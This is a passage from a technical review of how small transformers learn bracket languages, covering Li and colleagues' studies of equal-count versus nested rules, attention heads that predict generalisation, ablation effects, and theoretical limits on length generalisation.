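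Weight decay made networks with the same settings behave more alike, but the rule it favoured depended on the number of layers. It pushed one-layer and three-layer networks towards the equal-count rule and two-layer networks towards the nested rule. With the strongest weight decay, all the two-layer networks learned the nested rule, at least approximately. If weight decay favours whichever rule a network can carry out with smaller weights, then that rule differs between architectures. This complicates the idea that networks generalise hierarchically because the hierarchical account of the data is simpler, since a grammar that is simpler to write down may not be simpler for every network to implement.

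The number of heads per layer had no detectable effect. Changing only the random starting weights, or only the random order of the training data, often changed OOD accuracy by ten percentage points or more, and in the most extreme cases by over 90.

Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, all of which scored above 60% on the OOD strings. They take this as evidence that recurrent networks favour hierarchy. But the LSTMs without attention that McCoy and colleagues trained on English questions and tense almost always followed the linear rule. LSTMs may be particularly suited to the bracket task because they can track depth as they read one bracket at a time.

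Li and colleagues tested whether the transformers fell into groups by comparing the probabilities that each network assigned to the 1,000 OOD strings. They plotted the networks with t-SNE, which places items with similar lists of numbers near each other. One cluster followed the equal-count rule, another strongly favored the nested rule, and a small third cluster did something else. Li and colleagues conclude that the networks fall into distinct types, with no continuum between the rules.

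That describes the one-layer networks well but the deeper ones less well, since only 28 of the 180 deeper networks reached 90% and only three labelled every OOD string false. Li and colleagues also checked which networks settled during training, meaning that their OOD accuracy stayed at or below 20%, or at or above 80%, for nearly all the remaining steps. Only 53% of the transformers settled. Those that settled on the nested rule often did so long after they had mastered the ID strings, as in structural grokking. Saying that a network in this population "follows the nested rule" therefore usually means that it does so on most strings.

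### The first-symbol rule

The small third cluster consists of one-layer networks that label an OOD string true if it begins with an opening bracket and false if it begins with a closing one. Li and colleagues call this rule FIRST-SYMBOL. They found it only among the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay. The 60 trained with weight decay all followed the equal-count rule.

The first-symbol rule gives an OOD accuracy of about 55%. Half of all strings with equal counts begin with a closing bracket, and none of those strings is nested. Removing the nested strings therefore raises the share that begins with a closing bracket above half. With k brackets of each kind, the share is (k + 1)/(2k), which is 55% for strings of length 20.

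On ID strings, the rule would be around 75% accurate. It classifies every true string correctly but misclassifies about half the false strings, because they also begin with an opening bracket. The networks in this cluster scored at least 99% on these strings, so they can't have been relying on the first bracket alone.

Li and colleagues suggest that these networks contain a *vestigial circuit*, a mechanism that was useful early in training and is no longer needed. On their account, a network first learns to check the opening symbol because that is an easy way to get many answers right. It later learns to compare the counts and to suppress the older check on ID strings. It is not trained to suppress the check on OOD strings, so the check still determines the answer there.

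They offer two kinds of evidence. The first is that weight decay should remove machinery that no longer reduces the loss. The second comes from the training histories of one-layer networks that ended up with the equal-count rule. Many of these networks went through periods of close to 55% OOD accuracy, and at the saved checkpoints with such scores, they almost always classified by the first symbol. Two- and three-layer networks passed through the same scores without using the first-symbol rule, so the score alone doesn't show that a network is using it.

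Research on other tasks makes the role of weight decay plausible. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) describes a small network that first memorises its training examples, then forms a general procedure alongside the memorised answers. In a final "cleanup" phase, weight decay removes the memorised solution, and the sum of the squared weights drops sharply. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) studies networks trained on data with some deliberately wrong labels, in which stronger weight decay left a smaller share of neurons devoted to memorising.

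However, a network could produce the same behaviour more simply by applying the rule "true if the counts are equal and the first bracket is an opening one" to every string. This rule labels every ID string correctly, because the true strings pass both checks and the false strings have unequal counts. All the OOD strings have equal counts, so the first bracket determines their label. This network would give the same outputs as one that switches to the first-symbol rule on OOD strings, but it would not need a way to suppress anything.

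The two explanations can both be true, since the check on the first bracket could be a leftover that became half of the combined rule. Evidence that the network learned the check before it could compare counts would support the vestigial account specifically. But Li and colleagues' chart of the training histories leaves blank every checkpoint with an in-distribution accuracy below 99%, which is the period when the check would have been useful. The effect of weight decay doesn't settle the question either, because weight decay would also tend to remove an unnecessary second condition from a combined rule.

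### Heads that track violations

To predict which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues looked for attention patterns that reflect the nested rule's extra condition. They call a position j a *violation* if o(j) < c(j), meaning the depth there is below zero. Every OOD string has at least one violation.

They looked at the attention weights from the end marker to each bracket. Write a(j) for the weight that a head gives to position j. The head *favours violations* on a string if there is some threshold t > 0 such that

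a(j) ≥ t exactly when o(j) < c(j)

In other words, every violation gets more weight than every other bracket. The head *favours non-violations* if the same holds with o(j) ≥ c(j). Either pattern completely separates violations from non-violations, and Li and colleagues say that a head showing either one *tracks violations* on that string.

A *hierarchical head* tracks violations on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position. Among the ID strings, only false ones can contain both, because a properly nested string has no violations. A first-layer head is very unlikely to qualify, because each of its input vectors contains only a bracket and its position, and the depth at a position depends on all the brackets before it.

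Almost all the hierarchical heads are one of two types. A *violation-detecting* head always favours violations. A *sign-matching* head favours violations if the string ends below depth zero and non-violations otherwise. The table shows what each type would do with three strings.

| String | Depth after each bracket | Violation-detecting head favours | Sign-matching head favours |
|---|---|---|---|
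| `())())` (ID, false) | 1, 0, −1, 0, −1, −2 | positions 3, 5 and 6 | positions 3, 5 and 6 |
| `)((()(` (ID, false) | −1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 2 | position 1 | positions 2 to 6 |
| `())(()` (OOD) | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | position 3 | positions 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 |

Of the networks that had hierarchical heads on ID strings, 81% had only sign-matching heads, 9% had only violation-detecting heads, 8% had both, and 2% had neither.

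A head's type can differ between ID and OOD strings. Every OOD string ends at depth zero, so a sign-matching head on those strings is one that favours non-violations. Li and colleagues found that heads that were hierarchical on ID strings were also hierarchical on OOD strings 77% of the time, and that some heads changed from sign-matching on ID strings to violation-detecting on OOD strings.

This could happen if the key at each position encodes the depth there and the query at the end marker encodes the final depth. The product of query and key is then positive wherever the two depths have the same sign, which gives a sign-matching pattern. But when the final depth is zero, all the products are zero, and the pattern depends on small influences that made no difference in training and could push the head's attention in either direction. This is only one possible design, but if some heads work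 this way, their behaviour on ID strings doesn't determine their behaviour on OOD strings.

### How well the heads predict the rule

Li and colleagues used their observation to predict which of the 180 two- and three-layer networks would follow the nested rule on OOD strings. They predicted that a network would do so if it had at least one hierarchical head on ID strings, and they counted it as following the rule if its OOD accuracy was above 50%.

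The test had a *precision* of 0.96, so 96% of the networks it flagged followed the nested rule by this standard. Its *recall* was 0.68, so it flagged 68% of the networks that followed the rule. Some of the networks it missed may carry out the rule without any distinctive attention pattern. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) showed that a transformer can check brackets with uniform attention, which gives equal weight to every position.

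A precision of 0.96 is easier to reach with a cut-off as lenient as 50%, and when most of the networks follow the nested rule anyway. Most two-layer networks leaned toward that rule, and predicting it for every two-layer network with strong weight decay would have been right every time. The heads' predictions therefore need to be compared with predictions based on the training settings alone.

Li and colleagues made this comparison with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This measure applies to any method that gives higher scores to networks more likely to follow the nested rule. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen network that follows the rule scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, with a tie counting as half. For example, if two networks that follow the rule score 0.9 and 0.4 and two that break it score 0.6 and 0.1, three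 of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Predicting a network's rule from its attention heads gave an AUROC of 0.85, while predicting it from the training settings alone gave 0.95. A developer who has already trained and tested many networks with the same settings can therefore predict the rule better from those settings, and has little need to examine the network's internals.

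The order reversed when Li and colleagues held out a combination of settings and tested the predictors on networks trained with it. The AUROC fell to 0.54 for the settings, hardly better than guessing, and to 0.73 for the heads. A predictor based on settings has mostly learned which rule goes with which combination, which is of little use for a new combination. The heads carry some information that transfers, but an AUROC of 0.73 is still modest, since it means ranking more than a quarter of the pairs wrong.

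Hierarchical heads also predicted differences between networks trained in the same way. Among the two- and three-layer networks, for every combination of depth and weight decay that produced OOD scores both above and below 50%, the median score of the networks without a hierarchical head was at or below the bottom quartile of those with one. Differences in settings can't explain this gap, so it is better evidence that the heads predict a network's rule than the precision of 0.96.

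*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) discusses what a finding about some networks reveals about networks outside the sample, and notes that researchers often struggle to say which population they have sampled. Here, all the numbers describe an explicit population, a grid of 18 combinations with 15 networks each, and a different grid would give a different precision. The drop from 0.85 to 0.73 gives an idea of how much predictive power is lost on networks just outside the sample.

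### What happens when the patterns are removed

An attention head can predict a network's rule without helping to carry it out. To find out what the attention patterns do, Li and colleagues forced every head in a network to attend equally to all earlier positions and changed nothing else. This ablation destroys any violation-tracking pattern, but the nested rule remains possible because uniform attention is enough to implement it.

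They sorted the networks by the type of hierarchical head each had on OOD strings. In networks with violation-detecting heads, flattening the attention lowered OOD accuracy, as one would expect if the heads help carry out the nested rule. In networks with sign-matching heads, flattening the attention raised OOD accuracy, so the attention pattern had been lowering it, even though both types of head were about equally good signs that a network followed the nested rule.

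Li and colleagues present this as a case where an internal pattern predicts a rule that it suppresses, but results in their appendix qualify this claim. The earlier predictions used heads classified on ID strings, while the reversal appears only when heads are classified on OOD strings. With the ID classification, ablating either type of head tended to lower OOD accuracy. A head that is sign-matching on ID strings may be violation-detecting on OOD strings, so the two classifications put different networks into the "sign-matching" group. The heads used for the predictions therefore did not, on the whole, work against the nested rule.

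The dissociation still holds for heads classified on out-of-distribution strings. Those heads also predict the rule, with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.53, but classifying them requires the same strings whose labels one wants to predict.

Where a sign-matching head puts its attention helps explain the reversal. On an OOD string, the head attends to every bracket except the violations, which make the string false under the nested rule. Making the attention weights equal restores some attention to the violations, so the network is more likely to detect them if an earlier layer has marked their positions.

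A network needs the depth at each position, or something close to it, to separate violations from other positions. A network that only compares totals doesn't need that information. A sign-matching head may therefore indicate that the network has the main information the nested rule requires, even if the head uses it badly on OOD strings.

This fits both explanations that Li and colleagues propose. The heads may be *spandrels*, a term from evolutionary biology for by-products of something useful, or they may work properly on ID strings and malfunction on OOD ones. Li and colleagues reject a third explanation, that the heads are vestigial, because heads that are sign-matching on OOD strings were more common in networks trained with weight decay, which should remove leftovers. That is reasonable evidence against it, but it does not show which of the other two is correct.

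Flattening all the heads at once also disables heads that have nothing to do with violations. Li and colleagues chose this method so that every network got the same treatment. They also tried flattening heads one at a time and replacing attention with its average, and the effects went in the same direction. Flattening single heads had smaller effects, and the chart of those results shows only the head in each network whose removal changed OOD accuracy the most, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its typical size.

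*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) observes that studies of network internals usually call a method causal if it intervenes on the network and compares the result with normal operation. By that standard, Li and colleagues' ablations are causal evidence, but their forecasts are not. *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), an early workshop paper on the same task, had already questioned whether intervention is the only basis for explaining what a network does. The bracket results partly support this doubt, since observation was enough to predict the rule but would have been misleading about what some of the heads contribute.

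### Ablation on familiar and unfamiliar strings

The ablations that substantially changed OOD accuracy had very little effect on ID accuracy. Flattening all the attention lowered ID accuracy by about half a percentage point on average, and the largest loss that Li and colleagues report for networks with any type of hierarchical head was 77 strings out of 1,000. The effects on ID and OOD accuracy were weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who tested the heads only on ID strings would probably have concluded that they hardly matter.

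Li and colleagues suggest that the networks contain backup circuits, which can take over on in-distribution strings when the attention patterns are removed but are unreliable on out-of-distribution strings. They conclude that an ablation with no effect is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

The conclusion is sound, but the design of the data can explain much of the result without any backup circuits. The two rules always agree on ID strings, so ID accuracy can't distinguish them before or after an ablation. If flattening the attention turned a network that follows the nested rule into one that compares totals, its ID accuracy would stay the same while its OOD accuracy would fall to zero. Uniform attention is also what a network needs to compare totals, as the head that averages +1s and −1s illustrates.

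This affects any ablation study with ambiguous training data. In-distribution accuracy can show only whether the network still has *some* rule that fits the data. To find out whether a component supports a particular rule, researchers have to remove it and measure the effect on inputs where that rule gives a different answer from the other candidate rules.

Evidence about components from ID data sometimes also holds on OOD data. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a way to select the parts of a network that matter for a task, keeping only those that are still selected when the dataset changes slightly. In image recognition, parts chosen this way using ordinary photographs kept their accuracy on unusual ones much better than parts chosen by a standard method. That result concerns which parts are enough to produce good answers, whereas Li and colleagues asked how removing a pattern affects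 the choice between two rules. Still, it suggests that some of the mismatch between ID and OOD findings could come from unstable ways of choosing the parts to study.

### The same test on English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 transformers that turn English statements into questions, trained on ambiguous data as in Qin and colleagues' experiments. Each has six layers, eight heads per layer and about 19 million parameters. The networks differ essentially only in their random seeds, so their settings can't be used to tell which rule they follow. All of them were perfect on ID data, but on OOD sentences they split into a linear group and a hierarchical group. OOD accuracy here is the average probability that a network assigns to the main clause's auxiliary as the first word of the question.

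Li and colleagues looked for an attention head in the first three layers that attends to the auxiliary of the main clause when the network reaches the marker that calls for a question. The head had to give the auxiliary more than 0.2 of its attention on at least 80% of ID sentences. Of the 79 networks, 59 had such a head. Using the head's presence to predict whether a network followed the hierarchical rule, again with a cut-off of 50%, gave a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85.

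| | Hierarchical rule | Linear rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the head | 45 | 14 | 59 |
| Lacks the head | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 53 | 26 | 79 |

About 67% of the networks followed the hierarchical rule, compared with 76% of those with the head and 40% of those without it. The head helps predict the rule, and the gap in average OOD accuracy between the two groups remained when Li and colleagues varied both thresholds over a wide range. But predictions based on the head would have been right for only 57 of the 79 networks, compared with 53 if the hierarchical rule were predicted for every network.

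Part of the problem is how the head is defined. The ID questions are ambiguous because the main clause's auxiliary is always also the first auxiliary in the sentence, so on those questions a head that finds the main auxiliary can't be distinguished from one that finds the first. If some of these heads find the first auxiliary, we would expect some networks to have the head and still follow the linear rule, as 14 did. The bracket heads are better evidence in this respect because the false ID strings contain violations, and a head that separates violations from other positions is responding to something the equal-count rule ignores.

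Li and colleagues disabled the English heads in all 59 networks, either by flattening their attention or by replacing it with its average pattern. On average, flattening changed OOD accuracy by −0.7 percentage points and replacement changed it by +0.2, both small enough to be chance. ID accuracy stayed perfect in every network. At one point Li and colleagues describe the causal evidence as agreeing with the prediction, but an effect of about zero is not evidence that the heads either carry out or suppress the hierarchical rule. Other heads might do the same job, or the attention pattern might be a by-product. Li and colleagues therefore treat the reversal in the bracket networks as proof that a reversal can happen, without claiming that it is common.

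*Position* (2026) argues for studying networks through their training and proposes that an explanation of a network's internals should predict when the network will generalise, when it will fail, and which interventions would change that. The bracket heads predict generalisation and failure fairly well, and the English heads do so somewhat less well. The evidence on interventions is mixed for the bracket heads, and there is none from the English heads.

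Li and colleagues' method also depends on conditions that are rare outside such experiments. They knew both candidate rules in advance, which told them what pattern to look for, and they could train hundreds of networks to check whether the pattern correlated with the rule. If they had not thought of the nested rule, they would have had no reason to look at violations. Li and colleagues expect the approach to be harder to apply to larger models, where single heads matter less and the possible rules are unknown. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) likewise describes detecting generalisation failures as a significant challenge for current methods. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that read a large language model's activations help AI agents predict how the model's behaviour will change when someone edits the prompt.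 Agents with the tools did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

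## Longer and deeper inputs

Li and colleagues' networks differed on strings no longer than the training strings. On longer strings, a network can also fail because it carries out the intended rule less and less precisely. Researchers call success on inputs longer than any in training *length generalisation*.

A transformer applies the same weights to 20 brackets as to 2,000, but some of the numbers its procedure relies on change as the string grows. A procedure that works on short strings may therefore fail on long ones.

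### How precision fades

Suppose an attention head has to find one particular bracket, such as the partner of a closing bracket. It gives that bracket a score (the scaled product of query and key) that is 5 higher than the score of every other position. In a string with n positions, the bracket's attention weight is

e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1)

If the top-scoring position leads the others by a gap of 5, it gets a weight of about 0.89 at n = 20, 0.43 at n = 200 and 0.07 at n = 2,000. The weight falls because each added position takes a small share, an effect called *attention dilution*. To keep the weight at 0.89 with 2,000 positions, the head would need a gap of about 9.7, and in general the gap has to grow with the logarithm of n. Training on strings of 20 puts little pressure on the network to widen the gap, because 0.89 is already enough to get the right answer. Forcing a head to put all its weight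 on its top-scoring position would remove the dilution, and Friedman and colleagues tried this on their bracket networks.

Counting has a similar problem. In the two-layer bracket checker described earlier, the first head averages +1s and −1s, which gives 0 at the end of a string with equal numbers of each. In a string of even length n, the counts can only differ by an even number, so the network must distinguish 0 from averages as small as 2/n in magnitude. This gap shrinks from 0.05 at n = 40 to 0.005 at n = 400.

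Suppose the next layer treats any average between −0.025 and 0.025 as zero. The network then makes no mistakes on strings of up to 40 brackets. But a string of 400 brackets, 204 opening and 196 closing, has an average of 0.02, so the network accepts it as balanced.

Position embeddings can cause a more abrupt failure. Many transformers add a separate learned vector for each position to the token there. If no training string is longer than 40 tokens, training never adjusts the vector for position 41, which keeps its random starting values. Some designs avoid this by computing the vectors from a fixed formula or by encoding only the distance between two positions, though later layers may still receive values that did not occur in training. Others leave out position information, but the network can still learn something about order because each position attends only to itself and earlier ones.

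### A wrong rule or an imprecise one

One could also describe the network that accepts 204 and 196 as following a different rule, in which the counts must differ by less than n/40. This rule gives the same outputs at every length, so the outputs can't show which description is better. The descriptions differ about the mechanism and how to repair it. If the network already computes the right quantity, a sharper threshold would extend its range. A sharper threshold would not help a network that compares totals when its builders intended the nested rule, because that network ignores the depth at earlier positions.

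A wrong rule and imprecision often produce different errors. A network with the wrong rule makes mistakes even at the training length if the test includes the right strings, which can be as short as `())(()`. Imprecision causes errors that begin beyond the training length and occur mainly on borderline strings, such as those with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Varying length and structure separately therefore helps distinguish the two. Even then the cause may be unclear, because a network could have learned a rule with a built-in limit, such as a maximum depth of 10, and its errors would also begin only beyond the training data.

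### Limits on self-attention

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, studied how a transformer of fixed size handles strings that grow without limit. The strongest results are about *hard attention*, where each head attends only to its top-scoring position. Hahn proved that for any such transformer, one can fix some of the symbols in a long string so that the heads attend to them, and the output then depends on only a bounded number of the remaining symbols, however long the string is.

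To apply this to brackets, Hahn makes the first fifth of the string opening brackets and the last fifth closing ones. The symbols in between still determine whether the string is properly nested, but the transformer's output depends on almost none of them, so the transformer must misclassify some strings, even with a single bracket type.

The proof doesn't work for languages with a depth limit, because it requires a language in which fixing a few symbols of a string can't determine whether the string is valid. If the maximum depth is 4, five opening brackets in a row make any string invalid.

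Ordinary transformers use *soft attention*, which spreads weight over all positions. Hahn proved that in these networks, changing any one symbol except the last changes the final vector by at most a constant divided by the string length n. The dilution example fits this pattern, since e⁵ is about 148 and the weight is therefore roughly 148/n for large n. The constant depends on the network's parameters, and with a constant of 148 the effect becomes severe only once strings are hundreds of brackets long.

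As a result, when a soft-attention transformer predicts the next symbol in Dyck-2 with no depth limit, its loss stays above the best possible value by a fixed amount as strings grow. This limits the network's confidence but not necessarily its accuracy. A network that gives the correct closing bracket a probability of 0.501 and the wrong one 0.499 always chooses correctly, though its loss is hardly better than guessing. Hahn could not prove a limit on accuracy, and explains that proving a limit as strong as the hard-attention result would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

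The two-layer bracket checker is compatible with these limits because it is correct at every length only if its feed-forward part can distinguish zero from negative numbers arbitrarily close to zero.

### Tasks with short programs

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, tried to predict which tasks transformers will learn well enough to handle longer inputs. They used a version of RASP, a programming language for describing what transformers can compute. Each line of a program corresponds to at most one transformer layer, and the language has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. They conjecture that a transformer trained to near-perfect in-distribution accuracy is likely to generalise to longer inputs if:

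1. a single transformer can do the task at every length
2. a short program in this language describes how
3. the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails elsewhere

One of their examples is counting from one number to another, such as 2, 3, 4, 5. A short program can do this by looking up the last number written and adding one until it reaches the end point. Transformers trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect on sequences of 100. Those trained with a maximum length of 60 or more stayed close to perfect up to 150, the longest length tested. By contrast, *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) lists addition and parity (whether a string has an odd number of 1s) among the tasks that have no known program in this language and that transformers fail at unseen lengths.

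Li and colleagues' bracket data violate the third condition because a program that only compares totals fits all the training strings and is shorter than one that also checks every depth. The conjecture therefore covers failures that come from learning the wrong rule. Zhou and colleagues largely assume away imprecision by allowing infinite weights, which let a head put all its attention on one position at any length and so avoid Hahn's limit. They expect real networks to get somewhat worse with length, even those that have approximately learned the right program.

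However, a short program may not be easy to learn. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large transformer with random starting weights mixes many computations, so training may not find the short program among them. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that trained weights resemble the program's, and they leave identifying the mechanism to later work.

### How long the training strings must be

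Later theorists replaced RASP with C-RASP, a language whose programs can count how many positions so far meet some condition and compare these counts. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) gives a program for one bracket type with a maximum depth of 4. The program checks that the brackets nest correctly and that the depth never exceeds 4. Removing the depth limit gives a program for Dyck-1 at any depth. No C-RASP program exists for Dyck-2 at unlimited depth, where a network also has to remember the types of the open brackets.

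Huang and colleagues showed that an idealised learner eventually generalises to every length on exactly the languages that C-RASP can define, but they did not show how long the training strings must be. Yang and colleagues later asked whether anyone could calculate that length. They assume a learner that sees every string up to length N, correctly labelled, and knows an upper limit on the size of the correct program. N is long enough if any two programs within that limit that disagree on some string also disagree on one no longer than N.

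The shortest string that distinguishes the equal-count rule from the nested rule is `)(`, which has only 2 brackets. Other pairs of programs differ only on much longer strings. A program can store a depth limit of one million in 20 binary digits, but the shortest string that distinguishes it from the same program without the limit has 2,000,002 brackets.

Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute a sufficient N from the size of the program, even for programs that need only two layers. They showed how to turn a system of polynomial equations into a program that accepts at least one string if and only if the equations have a solution in whole numbers. If an algorithm could compute N, one could check every string up to that length to determine whether a solution exists. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can determine this for all such systems.

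For transformers with fixed numerical precision, the required string length has a bound, but the bound grows exponentially with the size of the program, and some programs require strings that long. These transformers also can't count without limit, so they can't handle Dyck-1 with unlimited nesting depth at every length.

These are worst cases over all programs of a given size, and they don't imply that a network needs enormous strings to learn the nested rule. But in general, passing every test up to some length can't rule out a program that fails on longer strings, even if the learner was trained perfectly on every short string.

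### Testing the theories on brackets

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, tested seven theories of transformers against the performance of trained networks on a range of tasks, including one with brackets. In that task, the networks read properly nested strings and, after each bracket, had to identify every symbol that could come next. An answer counted as correct only if the network got every position in the string right.

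In one experiment, they trained and tested networks with a single four-layer design on strings of the same length. In the other, they trained on strings of 8 to 32 bracket pairs and tested on strings of up to 256 pairs. For this they tried three network sizes and nine ways of encoding position, with five random seeds for each combination, for a total of 135 networks per language. A language passed if at least one network scored 90% or more at every length. The table compares the results with the predictions of two theories.

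| Language | Hard attention | C-RASP | Same length, up to 256 pairs | Trained on 8–32 pairs, tested up to 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1, depth at most 4 | Easy | Easy | Passed | Failed |
| Dyck-1, unlimited depth | Hard | Easy | Passed only up to 64 pairs | Passed, with one network |
| Dyck-2, depth at most 4 | Easy | Easy | Passed | Failed |
| Dyck-2, unlimited depth | Hard | Hard | Passed only up to 64 pairs | Failed |

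Only one network reached 256 pairs on unlimited Dyck-1. It had no position encoding and a special token at the start of each string, and the other four seeds with the same settings did not reach that length. Training can therefore find a solution that works at eight times the training length, but this result does not show that it usually does. The longer strings are also deeper. A random nested string typically reaches a depth of about 9 at 32 pairs and about 27 at 256 pairs.

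The failures on bounded depth are more surprising, because the longer test strings are no deeper than the training strings. One possible reason is that the network has to separate values that get closer together as the string grows. In unlimited Dyck-1, it only has to tell whether the depth is zero or positive. With a limit of 4, it also has to tell depth 3 from depth 4, since only depth 3 allows another opening bracket. Averaged over j positions, these depths become 3/j and 4/j, so the threshold between them must change with the string's length, whereas a threshold between zero and positive values can stay near zero. Altabaa and colleagues did not test this explanation.

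The best choice of position encoding depended on the task. Only models without position encoding succeeded on unlimited Dyck-1, but models that encoded relative distance did better on a task that required finding an earlier copy of a symbol.

A theory can also predict a failure correctly and be wrong about its cause. Several theories class parity as hard because transformers can't express it at every length. Altabaa and colleagues found that their networks could not learn parity even on eight-bit strings, scoring between 50% and 59% on the training examples. They attribute this to a difficulty in training, since a limit that appears only on longer strings can't explain it.

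### Repeating the same layers

Some procedures need more steps for larger inputs, but an ordinary transformer can't add steps because its number of layers is fixed. For example, if the deleting procedure described earlier removes every `()` in each pass, it needs as many passes as the string's maximum depth. A *looped transformer* can make extra passes by applying the same block of layers repeatedly.

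In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers on Dyck-1 strings of length below 20 and tested them on lengths from 20 to 60. The networks had a block of three layers and no position embeddings. Kuo and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the number of loops during training: always 20, the string length n, a random number within 5 of n, and a number drawn from a distribution that the network learns. They trained 18 networks with each method.

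| Loops during training | Accuracy with the network's own stopping rule | Accuracy with the best loop count for each string | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51.8% | 84.6% | 23.8 points |
| n | 34.2% | 66.6% | 33.3 points |
| n ± 5 | 85.4% | 88.2% | 18.7 points |
| Learned | 93.2% | 97.5% | 3.6 points |

The first column of scores is the one that matters in practice. For the second, the loop count is chosen using the correct answer, so the score shows only whether the network ever reached that answer. The standard deviations belong to the second column. When trained with 20 loops, many networks produced the right output at some loop but did not stop there. Training with a fixed loop count doesn't require the answer to be correct one loop earlier or later. Varying the count does, and this narrowed the gap between the two columns.

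Varying the loops made networks more consistent, but not necessarily correct. On a sequence-copying task, the learned stopping rule gave similar results across networks, but its accuracy was only 41.3%, compared with 54.4% for n ± 5. In that case, training reliably produced a computation that extends poorly. The bracket scores show how much the choice of loops matters, but not how much looping itself adds. Kuo and colleagues did compare looped and ordinary transformers, on binary addition, and the ordinary ones failed on inputs slightly longer than those in training.

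### Perfect at length 1,000

The success on the longest inputs comes from a different task, deciding whether an arithmetic expression is well formed. Wei (2026) trained networks on this task in *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*. The expressions use plus and multiplication signs, brackets and `id`, which stands for a number or variable. Wei trained four transformers on expressions of at most 12 symbols, and all four had perfect accuracy at those lengths.

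| Layers | Vector size | Number of weights | Beyond the training length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9,121 | Near chance by length 50 |
| 2 | 16 | 23,057 | Near chance by length 50 |
| 2 | 32 | 58,401 | Near chance by length 50 |
| 2 | 64 | 165,953 | 100% up to length 1,000 |

Wei describes the change between the last two rows as a phase transition. But the comparison gives one result per size, and other experiments have shown that networks trained with the same settings can generalise very differently, so part of the jump could be luck.

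The well-formed expressions in the long tests were all flat, like `id + id × id`. A flat expression alternates between `id` and an operator, so a network can recognise it by checking neighbouring symbols, without tracking brackets. The transformer that was perfect at length 1,000 scored 0% on `((id))`, which has five symbols and is well within the training length. Such nested expressions were rare in training. Dilution and untrained positions can't explain an error on such a short string. More likely, the network learned a rule that works for flat expressions and single brackets but not for brackets inside brackets.

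Success at length 1,000 shows that whatever the network does with flat expressions still works after an 80-fold increase in length, so neither dilution nor a shrinking margin has made it fail by that point. It gives no evidence about how the network handles nesting, because the test strings didn't require it to.

Training on more nested expressions improved the network's performance on deeper expressions but worsened it on longer ones. When about 30% of the training examples had a depth of 2 to 4, the same design handled pure nesting up to depth 7, but its accuracy on long expressions fell to 74.5% at length 100, 82% at length 500 and 75% at length 1,000. The added examples may have replaced the wrong rule with an imprecise version of the right one, although these scores alone don't show that.

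Wei also found that, in both layers of the successful transformer, most of the attention weight falls on a few positions near the start of the expression, a pattern called an *attention sink*. The attention maps show which positions receive weight but not what information the heads take from them, and Wei did not disable the pattern to test whether the network depends on it.

Wei mainly studied a neural cellular automaton, a grid of cells that update repeatedly, each using only the input symbols and the states of nearby cells. With 18,658 weights, it too was perfect on flat expressions up to length 1,000 and failed on nesting from depth 2 onwards. Training it on more nested examples again improved its results on depth and worsened them on length. Both systems succeed at length 1,000 and fail on `((id))`, even though they reach their answers by different steps. The transformer can move information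 across the whole expression in a single layer, while the automaton has to pass it from neighbour to neighbour.

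## What attention patterns and simplified copies reveal about bracket completion

An attention map like Wei's shows only part of a network, and two earlier studies examined how much such partial views can miss. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), Wen and colleagues asked what a single attention pattern or weight matrix reveals about how a transformer completes strings of brackets. Friedman and colleagues (2024) simplified one attention head and tested whether the simplified network still matched the original on unfamiliar strings.

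In both studies, two-layer transformers learn to predict the next bracket in a properly nested string. Whether a new bracket opens is partly random, so both teams scored only the closing brackets, which have one right answer. After `([][]`, for example, the only closing bracket allowed is `)`.

### The stack-like pattern

To choose the right closing bracket, a network must identify the type of the bracket at the top of the stack. A head can do this by putting most of its attention on that bracket and copying its type. Researchers call this a *stack-like* attention pattern.

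Yao and colleagues published a two-layer design of this kind in 2021. The first layer computes the nesting depth at every position, and the second attends to the most recent opening bracket whose depth equals the current depth. In `([][]` the depths are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, so at the last position the second layer attends to the round bracket at the start, the only opening bracket at depth 1.

Seeing this pattern in a trained network would suggest an explanation of how the network completes strings. Wen and colleagues investigated whether a network needs the pattern to complete them, and whether training usually produces it.

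### Completed pairs must cancel

A pair of brackets that has already opened and closed does not affect which bracket must close next, so inserting such a pair should leave later predictions unchanged.

To turn this into a condition on attention, Wen and colleagues assume a *minimal* first layer, which passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. In the second layer, each bracket b then contributes this vector to the final position:

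u(b) = exp(q · k_b) v_b

Here q is the query at the final position, and k_b and v_b are the bracket's key and value. The usual attention formula also divides by the sum of the exponentials, but that division makes no difference because the next step, layer normalisation, rescales the summed vector to a fixed length.

Now take a string that starts with either `(` or `[` and continues with β copies of the pair `[]`. Let w be the contribution of the first bracket and the start marker, and let s be the combined contribution of one pair. After normalisation, the head's output is

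(w + βs) / ‖w + βs‖

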